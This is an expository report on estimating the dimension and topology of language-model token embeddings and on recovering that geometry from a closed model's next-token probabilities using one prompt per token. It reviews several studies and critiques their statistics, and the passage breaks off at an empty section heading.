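# Recovering the token embedding geometry of a black-box language model from its responses to systematic prompts

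## What is hidden in a closed model and what its responses could reveal

A large language model is a program that continues text. It breaks text into tokens, such as words, word fragments and symbols, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Together, the vectors form a cloud of points. Anyone can measure the cloud's shape if the developer publishes the model's internals, but developers of proprietary models keep the vectors private. In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) proposed prompting such a model with every token in turn, recording the probabilities in its responses, and using them as substitute coordinates for the hidden points.

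### From one token to the next

The tokens come from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which the developer chooses before training. Common words usually get their own token, and rarer ones are split into pieces. For example, "encoded" might become "en", "code" and "d" (Dobriban, 2025, *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*). Vocabularies typically contain tens of thousands of tokens. GPT-2, an early general-purpose model from OpenAI, has 50,257, and Llemma-7B, an open model optimized for mathematics with about seven billion parameters, has 32,016 (Dey, Robinson and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing Large Language Model Behavior via Embedding Analysis*).

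Each token has an arbitrary index number. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), "cat" is token 5847, "dog" is 8392 and "democracy" is 3021, so the numbers don't show which words are related. The model first replaces each number with a vector from a table called the token input embedding, which has one row for each token. For Llemma-7B, the table has 32,016 rows and 4096 columns, or about 131 million numbers, roughly 2 percent of the model's parameters. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they stay fixed. Related words tend to have rows near each other, so "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "democracy". *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the table as a simple look-up in which a token gets the same row wherever it appears in the text, so information about its position has to come from elsewhere in the model.

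A row of 4096 numbers is a point in a 4096-dimensional space called the latent space. Most of that space is empty. The 32,016 points that correspond to tokens form the token subspace, whose shape the method aims to recover.

The rest of the path from prompt to response runs as follows. The rows for the tokens of the prompt, in order, fill the context window, which is the stretch of text that the model can take into account at once. Llemma-7B's window holds 4096 tokens (that this equals the number of columns in the table is a coincidence), while some of Google's Gemini models accept a million, according to *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025). The transformer, a neural network of many layers, converts the whole window into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, then the probability that token i comes next is

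p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_N)),

where N is the size of the vocabulary. The software draws one token at random from this distribution and adds it to the end of the window, dropping the oldest token if the window is full. Then the transformer runs again on the new window. A response of thirty tokens takes thirty such passes, each with its own 32,016 probabilities.

The transformer's layers also produce vectors, but these depend on context, so the same token has different vectors in different sentences. This report covers only the geometry of the fixed embedding table at the model's input.

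Responses carry information about the embedding table because, after the look-up, the row is all that remains of an input token. If two tokens had identical rows, swapping one for the other would never change the model's output probabilities. Since the transformer is a continuous function, rows that are close enough together must also lead to probabilities that are close together. The converse requires a theorem, because two tokens with quite different rows could still elicit the same response.

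### Three levels of access

How much of this process an outsider can observe varies. With an open model like Llemma-7B, the researcher has all of the model's parameters (its weights), including the embedding table, so there is nothing to recover. With less access, the researcher has no weights but receives the full list of next-token probabilities, all 32,016 of them in Llemma-7B's case. With the least access, the researcher sees only the text of the randomly drawn token and must estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting. This is slow and noisy. If a token's true probability is 0.1, an estimate from 100 repeats has a standard error of 0.03, and most tokens have probabilities far too small to show up in 100 repeats at all.

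Real services often fall between the second and third levels. Dobriban describes a "gray box" arrangement in which the provider returns the output and its probability, which is much less than the full list.

Here, "black box" means having no access to the weights or anything else inside the model, whether or not the model returns probabilities with its text. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for querying a model and observing its outputs, and classes access to log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities above) as grey-box. Its grey-box category also includes access to hidden activations and input embeddings, and someone who had the input embeddings would not need to recover them.

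### Vectors, distances and topology

"Recovering the geometry" could mean three things. The most ambitious is recovering the numbers in each token's vector. A less ambitious goal is recovering only the distances between tokens, which would be enough to tell that "cat" lies twice as far from "democracy" as from "dog". The least ambitious is recovering only the topology, meaning the features of a shape that no amount of bending or stretching changes.

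A wire shows the difference. If a straight 10 cm wire with eleven beads, one every centimetre, is bent into a half circle, the straight-line distance between the two end beads falls from 10 cm to about 6.4 cm. Adjacent beads are still 0.996 cm apart, but the further apart two beads were, the larger the fraction of their distance that is lost. The wire is still in one piece, and it still has dimension one because a single number, the position along the wire, locates any bead. Stretching an elastic wire unevenly also changes the distances between adjacent beads, but not the dimension or the connectedness. Cutting the wire or soldering its ends together is different, because cutting makes two pieces out of one and soldering makes one point out of two.

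Mathematicians call a permitted transformation a homeomorphism. It is a one-to-one correspondence between the points of two shapes that is continuous in both directions. Cutting breaks the continuity, and soldering breaks the one-to-one correspondence. Homeomorphic shapes have the same dimension, the same number of separate pieces and the same holes, but the distances between their points can all differ.

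*The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) tests its estimation method on known shapes, including one close to the wire example, a circle of radius 1. Distance between points on the circle was measured first along the arc and then straight across. The median estimate of the dimension was 0.98 with arc distances and 0.96 with straight-line distances, both close to the correct value of 1. The estimate of curvature, which depends on distances, went from about zero to −1.29. The choice of distance would therefore change an analysis of curvature but not one that needs only the dimension.

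The local dimension at a token is the number of independent directions in which the points near it spread out. A manifold is a shape that looks, close enough to any of its points, like ordinary flat space of one fixed dimension. A loop of wire is a manifold of dimension one, and the surface of a ball is a manifold of dimension two. A disc with a loop of wire attached is not a manifold, because the local dimension is two on the disc and one on the wire, and no single number is right where they join. Shapes assembled from manifolds of different dimensions are called stratified manifolds. In 2024, Robinson and colleagues concluded that the token subspaces of three open models, GPT-2, Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, are stratified manifolds.

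They also have a much lower dimension than the space around them. In Llemma-7B, the median local dimension was about 10 for tokens without digits, in a latent space of 4096 dimensions. This is roughly the base dimension, which is seen at larger radii around a token; very close to a token, an additional fiber dimension appears. *Chaos in reason* (2026) likewise found that an embedding table of about 150,000 points had a substantially lower dimension than random vectors in the same space.

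A finite set of separate points has almost no topology, since any one-to-one pairing of 32,016 points with another 32,016 is technically a homeomorphism. The topology of a vocabulary is therefore a useful notion only if the tokens are treated as a sample from a continuous shape that fills the gaps between them. Robinson, Dey and Kushner explicitly adopt this view, and their claim to recover the topology is about that underlying shape. The shape is an idealization, since nobody can observe it between the tokens, and where there are few tokens, several different shapes may fit equally well.

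Distances between tokens would be more useful than the topology, but the topology is a better goal, at least at first, because the responses alone don't determine the distances. A response depends on the table and the transformer together. Suppose someone distorted the latent space by a homeomorphism h, moving each row x of the table to h(x), and then inserted the inverse of h in front of the transformer. Every probability in every response would stay the same, and so would the topology, but the distances between tokens could be almost anything. Without some assumption about how the transformer works internally, no one could use the responses to tell the original model from the distorted one.

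The loss matters in practice because many common uses of embeddings, such as listing a token's nearest neighbours, rely on distances. The journal version, *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* (2025), states that relationships between the distances of nearby tokens survive the recovery even though the values change. That seems too strong, because a bead on the elastic wire that started out slightly nearer to its left neighbour can end up much nearer to its right one. A homeomorphism guarantees that points which approach each other in one shape also approach each other in the other, but it does not guarantee that a token's neighbours keep the same ranking.

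### Why researchers want the geometry

The simplest reason to recover embeddings from a model's responses is that closed models matter most in practice. Dobriban noted in 2025 that the most powerful generative models were closed and ran on their providers' own computers. Methods of analysis that start from the embedding table cannot be used on such models.

Dey and colleagues offered an early example of what one could learn from the analysis. GPT-2 has 1,694 numeric tokens, most of which cluster in their own region. Llemma-7B has only 44, which do not form a cluster. They argued that a continuous transformer will tend to treat tokens in one such region as interchangeable, which would ruin its arithmetic. They also reported that, of some 160,000 mathematical queries, Llemma-7B correctly answered five times as many as GPT-2. The argument is plausible, but the comparison lends it little support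 because Llemma-7B is more than fifty times the size of GPT-2 and had been optimized for mathematics. It would presumably have done much better however its numeric tokens were arranged.

A more specific use is to find tokens with odd neighbourhoods. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested whether the surroundings of every token in four open models were consistent with a smooth manifold without sharp curvature. Between 33 and 68 tokens per model failed. Many of these were word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word. Some irregular tokens have several meanings, such as "affect" and "monitor", which can each be a noun or a verb. They predict from the mathematics that a prompt containing such a token will produce less stable responses than an equivalent prompt without it, but they left experiments on this to future work.

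They found that Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical vocabularies, yet the irregularities in the two models differ markedly. If that holds generally, a list of troublesome tokens compiled on an open model would be of no use for a closed one, even when the two share a vocabulary, and researchers would have to examine the closed model itself.

The 2024 studies by Dey and colleagues and by Robinson, Dey and Sweet started from the embedding table, so they covered only open models. The four-model study of 2025 had the same restriction because it needed the distances between all pairs of tokens. Robinson, Dey and Kushner sought to remove this restriction in a March 2025 preprint and then in the journal *Mathematics* that October. They claim that, for almost every model and almost every choice of what to record, collecting enough of the probabilities in a model's responses to single-token prompts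 gives coordinates in which the token subspace has the same topology as in the hidden table. The coordinates do not reproduce the vectors or the distances between them.

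## Measuring the geometry when the vectors are known

To check recovered coordinates, researchers need the true geometry for comparison, and only an open model provides it. The model's embedding table gives the position of every token but not the dimension of the shape the tokens lie on, so researchers have to estimate the dimension from how the tokens cluster.

### Counting the neighbours of a token

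The method that Robinson and colleagues set out in 2024 rests on how volume grows with radius. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In a flat space of dimension n, the volume within radius r of a point is

v = K rⁿ,

where K is a constant. Taking logarithms gives log v = log K + n log r, a straight line whose slope is the dimension.

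When a shape is known only from sample points, the number of points in a region is a good substitute for its volume if the points are spread roughly evenly. For each token, the researcher computes the distance to every other token, sorts the distances, and plots the logarithm of the number of tokens within each distance against the logarithm of the distance. The slope is the local dimension at that token. The unknown volume per token shifts the line up or down without changing its slope.

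Suppose, for example, that 10 tokens lie within distance 1.00 of "cat", 67 within 1.10 and 174 within 1.33. The slope between distances 1.00 and 1.10 is log(67/10) / log(1.10/1.00), or about 20. Between 1.10 and 1.33 it is log(174/67) / log(1.33/1.10), or about 5. The tokens therefore spread in about 20 directions near "cat" but seem to spread in only about 5 further out.

A strip of paper shows how one shape can have two slopes. The strip is 2 cm wide and very long, with dots scattered evenly at 1,000 per square centimetre. Circles of increasing size, centred on a dot on the strip's centre line, have the following expected dot counts.

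| Radius (cm) | Dots inside the circle | Slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 196 | – |
| 0.5 | 785 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3,142 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 7,653 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 15,832 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 31,916 | 1.01 |

Up to a radius of 1 cm, the circle lies entirely on the paper and the count grows as it would in a plane. Beyond that, the circle extends past both edges, new dots come only from the two ends, and the count increasingly grows as it would on a line.

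### Base, fiber and reach

Robinson and colleagues used a strip of this kind in 2025 to introduce their model of the token subspace, the fiber bundle. A fiber bundle consists of a base, the part that extends over long distances, and a copy of a small shape, the fiber, at every point of the base. In the strip, the base runs along the length and the fiber runs across the width. The slope at small radii is the base dimension plus the fiber dimension (1 + 1), and the slope at larger radii is the base dimension alone. For "cat" in the invented example, the base dimension would be 5 and the fiber dimension 15. The base can be thought of as signal and the fiber as noise, although a fiber bundle can also describe data without noise.

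In a fiber bundle, the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise, because all the shape's directions are present around every point from the smallest radii on. As the radius grows, the short directions run out and no new ones appear. A rising slope is a sign that the shape is not a fiber bundle. An example is the disc with a loop of wire attached. Around a point on the wire half a centimetre from the join, the slope is 1 until the radius reaches half a centimetre, and then it rises as the circle takes in more of the disc.

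This reasoning holds only for radii that are small compared with the shape's bends. If a wire is bent into a hairpin with its legs 1 cm apart, the slope around a bead on one leg is 1 until the radius passes 1 cm. Then the beads on the other leg enter the count and the slope rises sharply, although the wire is one-dimensional everywhere. Mathematicians describe the safe range using the shape's reach, the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the shape has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, and the hairpin's is at most half a centimetre because a point midway between the legs is equally close to both. A shape has a small reach if it curves tightly or folds back close to itself.

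### The 2024 estimates

Robinson and colleagues fitted the slope to a middle band of counts, because the few nearest tokens make a noisy sample and distant ones add the effects of curvature and other parts of the shape. They started the band at 10 tokens for GPT-2, about 100 for Llemma-7B and about 150 for Mistral-7B, and acknowledged that the right band depended on the individual curves.

The median dimension of non-numeric tokens was 498 in GPT-2 (interquartile range 384 to 566), 10.5 in Llemma-7B (9.4 to 11.2) and 5.6 in Mistral-7B (5.1 to 6.1). Numeric tokens had lower dimensions in all three models. Their median was 15.8 in GPT-2, and in the other two models many had dimension 0, meaning that they had no near neighbours.

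The evidence that these shapes are stratified was strongest for GPT-2. The curves for "#", "$" and "¢" had visible knees, where one straight segment meets another with a different slope. The authors took a knee as a clear sign that a space is not a manifold, but the strip of paper is a manifold and its curve has a knee.

Llemma-7B's curves showed no clear knees. In a t-SNE plot of its tokens, the local dimension changed abruptly along a line. But t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a flat page, distorts distances, so tokens that are next to each other on the page may be far apart in the embedding table. Dey and colleagues argued more simply that the token subspace is not a manifold because the estimated dimension varies from token to token. But estimates vary even on a perfect manifold. On the circle used to check the method, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.945 to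 1.01, so the argument needs a way to tell real variation from sampling error.

The 2024 study also estimated curvature, by adding a term to the equation of the line:

log v = log K + n log r − Ric · r² / (6(n + 2)).

Ric is the Ricci scalar curvature, which measures how much the volume of a small ball differs from its volume in flat space. It is positive where the volume is smaller than in flat space, as on a sphere, and negative where it is larger, as on a saddle. A negative value makes the plotted curve bend upwards. The median for non-numeric tokens was −63 in GPT-2, −169 in Llemma-7B and −5,036 in Mistral-7B, and the authors concluded that all three token subspaces are strongly negatively curved.

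These curvature estimates are much less reliable than the dimension estimates. On a flat disc, whose curvature is zero, the middle half of the estimates from the same method ranged from −65 to 117. The comparison between models is also doubtful because curvature has units of one over length squared. Making every row of a table ten times shorter would preserve its shape but make the curvature a hundred times larger, so part of the gap between Mistral-7B and GPT-2 could come from the length of their rows. A curve that bends upwards also has a slope that rises with radius, which is inconsistent with a fiber bundle. The abruptness of the bend determines whether it indicates negative curvature or a change of dimension.

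### Three tests at every token

In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson and colleagues replaced the inspection of curves with three statistical tests at every token. One tests the manifold hypothesis by looking for an abrupt change of slope. The other two test the fiber bundle hypothesis by looking for a rise in slope, one at smaller radii and the other at larger radii. Each test gives a p-value, the probability that a regular neighbourhood would produce a change at least as large by chance, and the published lists contain the tokens with p-values below 0.001. A test can miss an irregularity, so passing it does not show that a token is regular.

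Only changes at radii below the reach count as evidence. Reach is hard to estimate from a sample, and the paper's limit comes from inspecting the curves of some randomly chosen tokens. If the true reach is smaller than assumed, some rejections could come from a smooth shape that curves tightly. A rejection therefore means that either the neighbourhood is irregular or any manifold that fits it has high curvature.

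They tested the three models of 2024 and Pythia-6.9B, which belongs to a family of open models built for research. Each dimension column below lists the first quartile, the median and the third quartile.

| Model | Tokens | Latent dimension | Dimension, smaller radii | Dimension, larger radii | Manifold rejections | Fiber bundle rejections (smaller, larger radii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 768 | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 | 68 | 12, 7 |
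| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 4096 | 4096, 4096, 4096 | 8, 11, 14 | 33 | 0, 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 4096 | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 | 40 | 1, 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 4096 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 | 54 | 0, 0 |

The paper concludes from this evidence that none of the four token subspaces is a manifold without tight curvature, and that three of them are not fiber bundles either. For Llemma-7B, the evidence against a fiber bundle comes from a single token, "pax".

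Whether the number of manifold rejections is meaningful depends on how the p-values were corrected for multiple testing. Without correction, a test with a threshold of 0.001 would reject about 50 of 50,257 perfectly regular neighbourhoods by chance, and about 32 of 32,016. The published counts are 68 and 54 for the two larger vocabularies and 33 and 40 for the two smaller ones. According to the paper, the p-values in its summary account for multiple testing. If that correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance would produce almost no rejections and the counts are meaningful. If it covers only the several tests at one token, most of the listed tokens could be false alarms.

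Chance would not explain the most extreme cases. The smallest of 32,016 random p-values would typically be around 3 × 10⁻⁵, while Llemma-7B's smallest, for the token "clojure", is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the p-values are accurate at such small values, at least a few tokens in each model have irregular surroundings. It is less certain that every token on the full lists does.

The quartiles explain why GPT-2 seemed to have almost fifty times as many dimensions as Llemma-7B in the 2024 figures. GPT-2's 498 is in the range of its small-radius values in the later table, while Llemma-7B's 10.5 matches its large-radius median, apparently because the band started at 10 tokens in one model and 100 in the other. At larger radii the two models are much alike, with medians of 14 for GPT-2 and 11 for Llemma-7B.

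This weakens an argument by Dey and colleagues, who saw evidence of overfitting in Llemma-7B but not in GPT-2. Their criterion was a token dimension below half the latent dimension. Both models easily meet this criterion by the large-radius figures.

A token's dimension seems to vary with the kind of token it is. A poster by Robinson and colleagues shows several peaks in GPT-2's distribution of dimensions, with numbers, months, days of the week and compass directions in one group, single English words in another, and mostly word fragments in a third. It also shows the neighbourhood of "ember" in Mistral-7B, where the points appear to narrow to a pinch. But the picture keeps only three of 4096 directions, and such a projection can create pinches that the original shape does not have.

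The tests took about 12 hours per model on a desktop processor with 32 GB of memory and no graphics card. Almost all of that time went into computing the distance between every pair of tokens, and the remaining steps took a few minutes. The number of pairs grows with the square of the vocabulary size. GPT-2 has about 1.26 billion pairs, and its full distance matrix takes up 20 GB at eight bytes per entry. The recent open model Gemma-4 has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so its matrix would take up about 550 GB, and a researcher would have to compute it in pieces or keep only the nearest neighbours.

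### How far to trust a dimension in the hundreds

High dimensions are hard to estimate from a few tens of thousands of points. At dimension 15, doubling the radius multiplies the count by 32,768, which is more than the whole vocabulary of Llemma-7B. At dimension 389, the count goes from 10 to 1,000 while the radius grows by just 1.2 percent. So a slope in the hundreds means that a token's nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it. This could be because the tokens spread out in hundreds of directions, or for another reason. The 2024 study checked its method on shapes with at most two dimensions, so those checks don't establish which explanation is correct.

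Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, proposed a different reason. The length of a row is its distance from the origin of the latent space, and many tables contain a cluster of unusually short rows, which Quemy calls a hub. Suppose ordinary rows have length 10. In a space of many dimensions, two of them will usually be nearly perpendicular, and so about 14 apart (10 × √2). A row near the origin is about 10 from all of them. Most tokens therefore have their nearest neighbours in the hub, all at nearly the same distance. As the radius passes 10, the count jumps and the slope becomes very steep, whatever the dimension of the rest of the table.

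To test this, Quemy ran the released code of the 2025 study on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, before and after removing the shortest tenth of the rows. At small radii the median dimension fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens above 300 fell from 82 percent to zero. At larger radii the median moved only from 46 to 57. The code rejected the manifold hypothesis at 3 tokens before the removal and at 2 after it. (Three in 4,000 is again close to what chance gives at a threshold of 0.001, if the code used the same one.)

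Deleting the shortest rows discards a tenth of the vocabulary, which is arguably too much, particularly in GPT-2, where those rows belong to frequent tokens. Quemy also tried scaling every row to the same length, which removes the hub without removing any token. With a different estimator, based on each token's 20 nearest neighbours, GPT-2's median fell from 52 to 24 with either method.

The effect is larger in some other models. Kataiwa and colleagues found that the dimension of Pythia's embedding table grew with model size, from 27 at 160 million parameters to 122 at 12 billion. Quemy reproduced those values, then removed the shortest rows, and the estimates fell to between 10 and 17 at every size. For Pythia-6.9B, the model in the 2025 table, the estimate fell from 78 to 15. Removing a random tenth of the rows did not lower the estimate for any model Quemy tried it on, so the fall does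 not come from having fewer tokens.

This is one preprint by a single author, but its explanation fits the published numbers well and makes it hard to accept the small-radius dimensions as counts of independent directions. The hub is a real part of the table, but it violates the assumption that tokens are spread evenly over the shape, and without that assumption the slope doesn't measure dimension. The larger-radius values are much less affected, but they also depend on the settings. Quemy's median of 46 for GPT-2 is more than three times the published 14, presumably because the code's default range of radii differs from the paper's.

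The estimated dimension also depends on the number of points. With another common estimator, which uses only the distances to the two nearest neighbours, Quemy got a dimension of 14 for the whole table of Pythia-160M, but a median of 161 for random samples of 1,000 of its tokens. With fewer points, the neighbours are farther away, and the hub then dominates. Without a hub, the same estimator tends to underestimate high dimensions. On artificial data of dimensions 5, 15, 40 and 80, it gave 5, 14, 28 and 45. *Less is More* (2025) estimated the dimension of the vectors that models compute for tokens in context. Its results also depended on the size of the neighbourhood and the sample, though they were stable within a reasonable range of settings.

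Quemy did not examine Llemma-7B, whose small-radius quartiles are the strangest in the table. All three equal 4096, the latent dimension. The 2024 study may help explain this, because the nearest 100 or so neighbours of the Llemma-7B tokens that Robinson and colleagues plotted were all at the same distance, so the curve began with a vertical line. They suspected rounding of the coordinates. A hundred short, almost identical rows would have the same effect, since they would all be the same distance from any other token.

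In either case, a vertical line has an infinite slope, and the largest dimension possible in a 4096-dimensional space is 4096, so the estimate seems to have reached its maximum. If it is based on those hundred neighbours, it cannot be a count of directions, because a hundred points around a token can spread in at most a hundred directions. Using 4096 rather than a value near 11 greatly changes how much data the recovery theorem requires.

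The dimension estimates at larger radii are the useful ones for comparison with recovered coordinates, and there the 2024 and 2025 estimates agree on a median of 10 or 11. *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* also states, citing the 2024 histogram, that every stratum of Llemma-7B has dimension 14 or less. This upper limit is doubtful because the third quartile in the 2025 table is 14, so up to a quarter of the tokens may have a higher dimension.

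## Collecting the responses: one prompt for every token

When the embedding table is public, a researcher can compare two tokens by the distance between their rows. When it is hidden, each token needs a substitute row. Algorithm 1 in *Probing the Topology of the Space of Tokens with Structured Prompts* builds one from the model's responses to a prompt that ends with the token. The researcher does the following:

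1. Choose a prefix, a sequence of tokens that will open every prompt.
2. Clear the context window, so that nothing from earlier prompts or responses remains in it.
3. Send the prefix followed by the token under study.
4. Let the model generate a response of m tokens.
5. At each of the m positions, record ℓ numbers, normally the probabilities of candidate tokens.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there are r responses, and combine them into one estimate of each probability.
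7. Write the mℓ numbers in a fixed order. They are the token's coordinates.

The researcher then moves on to the next token, until every token in the vocabulary has a vector. If p(i, j) is the j-th number recorded at position i, the vector is

(p(1,1), …, p(1,ℓ), p(2,1), …, p(2,ℓ), …, p(m,1), …, p(m,ℓ)).

Steps 1 to 3 ensure that prompts differ only in the token under study. Steps 4 and 5 supply the coordinates. With too few coordinates, separate parts of the token subspace can overlap, just as the shadow of a bent wire can cross itself even if the wire doesn't. The repeats in step 6 matter most when the researcher sees only text and has to estimate probabilities by counting. The order in step 7 is arbitrary but must be the same for every token, or the distance between two vectors would be calculated from unrelated numbers.

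The rule for what to record in step 5 is the measurement function, g. It also has to stay the same throughout.

A single token is an unusual prompt, and some of the responses are strange. After the fragment "ot", Llemma-7B continued with "ally, the same as the one in the previous section" and then the code for a figure. After a token that stands for a single byte, it produced a 1 and a long row of zeros. Strange text is not itself a problem, since the method uses only the probabilities. But in a row of zeros the next zero is presumably almost certain, so the later positions probably provide little information about the original token.

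### Clearing the context

A model's probabilities depend on everything in its context window. If "cat" and the response to it are still there when the researcher sends "dog", the new probabilities depend on both words. The coordinates for "dog" would then reflect the order of the prompts as well as the token itself, and the theorem behind the method would not apply, because it concerns a function of one token with everything else held constant.

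The problem would also grow with each prompt. With 30-token responses, each prompt and its response would add at least 31 tokens to the window. Llemma-7B's window of 4096 tokens would be full after about 132 prompts, which would cover less than half a percent of the vocabulary. From then on, the token under study would be one of 4096 tokens influencing the response.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, showed how strongly earlier text can interfere. They arranged common words at random on a grid or a ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, long sequences of words that followed its connections. With enough of this text in the window, the model's internal vectors for the words shifted to match the arrangement. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other in a later one. The model's next-token probabilities also shifted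 towards neighbouring words in the invented arrangement.

The effect had limits. The model already represents the days of the week in a circle, and that circle remained the dominant pattern when Park and colleagues put the days in a different order. A backlog of unrelated prompts would be less orderly than their sequences, so it might add more noise than new structure to the coordinates. The embedding table stayed fixed during their experiment, but Algorithm 1 has access to the table only through the probabilities.

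With an open model, clearing the context takes no extra work. Robinson, Dey and Kushner used the transformers library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Each call to the library's generate function starts from the prompt in that call, so the researcher passes only the prefix and the token. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* includes an example in which a call to generate returns the model's scores along with the text.

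### The prefix

Algorithm 1 works in principle with any fixed prefix. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) uses a similar arrangement to identify an unknown token from the model's internal state, by trying every candidate after a known prefix and looking for a match.

For Llemma-7B, Robinson, Dey and Kushner used only the start token as the prefix, which the model requires at the beginning of a text. They report that this shortest possible prefix worked well enough and suspect that the shortest prefix is often the best choice.

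The start token may matter more than this suggests. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, placed each of the 32,000 tokens of Llama 2 7B, a predecessor of Llemma-7B, at the beginning of the input. For 31,887 of them, a few coordinates of the internal vector became extremely large in the middle layers. The model rescales its vectors before each processing step, which then makes all the other coordinates very small, so those layers receive nearly the same input for almost every token. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, similarly found that when they removed the start token in Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at the first position pointed in nearly the same direction after two of the model's blocks, whatever the token was.

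A start token takes this first position, so the token under study comes second. Without the start token, the responses would probably carry less information about the token under study. How much less is unclear, because the two studies examined internal vectors, not the next-token probabilities after a lone token. Some information should remain, since late layers cancel the extreme values.

Models such as Qwen and Pythia do not use a start token, according to Peng and colleagues. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Sun and colleagues found extreme values for 98.4 percent of the vocabulary at the first position. Using no prefix with such a model therefore looks like a poor choice, and putting one arbitrary fixed token in front would be a simple precaution.

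### A model with four tokens

Suppose a model's whole vocabulary is "cat", "dog", "sat" and "while". The researcher sets m = 2 and ℓ = 2 and records the two largest probabilities at each position, whichever tokens they belong to. For now, assume the model always continues with the most probable token. The invented probabilities are listed in the order cat, dog, sat, while.

| Prompt | Probabilities at position 1 | Probabilities at position 2 | Response | Coordinates |
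|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.05, 0.05, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | sat while | (0.60, 0.30, 0.70, 0.10) |
| dog | 0.06, 0.04, 0.55, 0.35 | 0.12, 0.08, 0.12, 0.68 | sat while | (0.55, 0.35, 0.68, 0.12) |
| sat | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.05, 0.20 | while cat | (0.80, 0.10, 0.40, 0.35) |
| while | 0.45, 0.40, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.62, 0.28 | cat sat | (0.45, 0.40, 0.62, 0.28) |

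The distance between "cat" and "dog" is the square root of 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.02² + 0.02², or about 0.08. The next table gives all six distances. For comparison, its last column instead uses all four probabilities at the first position as the measurement.

| Pair | Top two probabilities, both positions | All four probabilities, position 1 |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| cat, sat | 0.48 | 0.74 |
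| cat, while | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| dog, sat | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| dog, while | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| sat, while | 0.52 | 0.86 |

Both measurements put "cat" and "dog" close together. Of the other two words, "while" is nearer to "dog" by the top two probabilities, but "sat" is nearer by the full list. The first measurement puts "while" nearer because it compares only the sizes of the top two probabilities, which are similar (0.55 and 0.35 for "dog", 0.45 and 0.40 for "while"), even though the model predicts quite different words after each.

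Suppose the software draws each token at random. After "cat", it will draw "while" instead of "sat" three times in ten. If the probabilities after "cat while" are 0.30, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.15, the coordinates of "cat" become (0.60, 0.30, 0.50, 0.30). This vector is 0.28 away from the first vector for "cat", which is further than the vector for "while" is. The two numbers from the first position haven't changed, because no random draw comes before them.

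Modenbach (2026), in *A geometric relation of the error introduced by sampling a language model's …*, describes how sampling destroys some of the information in the model's internal state. When the probability is spread over several tokens, the software still has to choose one, and only that token's embedding enters the model at the next step. Averaging over many responses would make the later coordinates more stable.

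### Three ways to measure a response

Robinson, Dey and Kushner tried three measurements on Llemma-7B, which they call Options 1, 2 and 3.

Option 1 records the three largest probabilities at each of 30 positions and ignores which tokens they belong to. The 90 numbers in each vector show how certain the model was at each step. Values of 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01 at one position mean that a single continuation dominated there, while 0.2, 0.19 and 0.18 mean that the model had several good candidates. Two tokens with unrelated continuations can match at one position, as "dog" and "while" nearly did above, but they are less likely to match at all 30.

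Option 2 aggregates the probabilities of all 32,016 tokens over the 30 positions in the response, so the vector appears to have 32,016 numbers, one for each token. The paper still counts the 30 positions when it checks the theorem's condition. This measurement records which tokens were likely but not their order. In the small example, if the lists of probabilities at the two positions were swapped, a response likely to run "sat while" would become one likely to run "while sat", but the measurement would stay the same.

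Option 3 uses all 32,016 probabilities at the first position only, and keeps the identity of every candidate. The paper describes only this option as deterministic, which implies that the responses for the other two involved random draws.

The long vectors contain less information than their length suggests. A model like Llemma-7B computes its 32,016 scores by multiplying an internal vector of 4096 numbers by a fixed matrix, so the scores can vary in at most 4096 independent directions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Finlayson, 2025) uses this fact to compress full next-token distributions without loss. The same compression should shorten the vectors of Option 3 about eightfold. It would change the distances between them, but the method isn't claimed to recover distances.

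Options 1 and 2 require the model to generate 32,016 × 30 = 960,480 tokens, while Option 3 requires 32,016. This number grows in proportion to the vocabulary size, the response length and the number of repeats. For a model with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, Options 1 and 2 would require about 7.9 million. The prompts don't depend on each other, so a researcher can run many at once.

The options differ more in storage. At four bytes per number, the coordinates for the whole vocabulary take up about 12 megabytes with Option 1 and 4.1 gigabytes with Option 2 or 3. Saving all 30 lists for every token, without aggregating them, would take about 123 gigabytes.

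### Settings when exact probabilities are available

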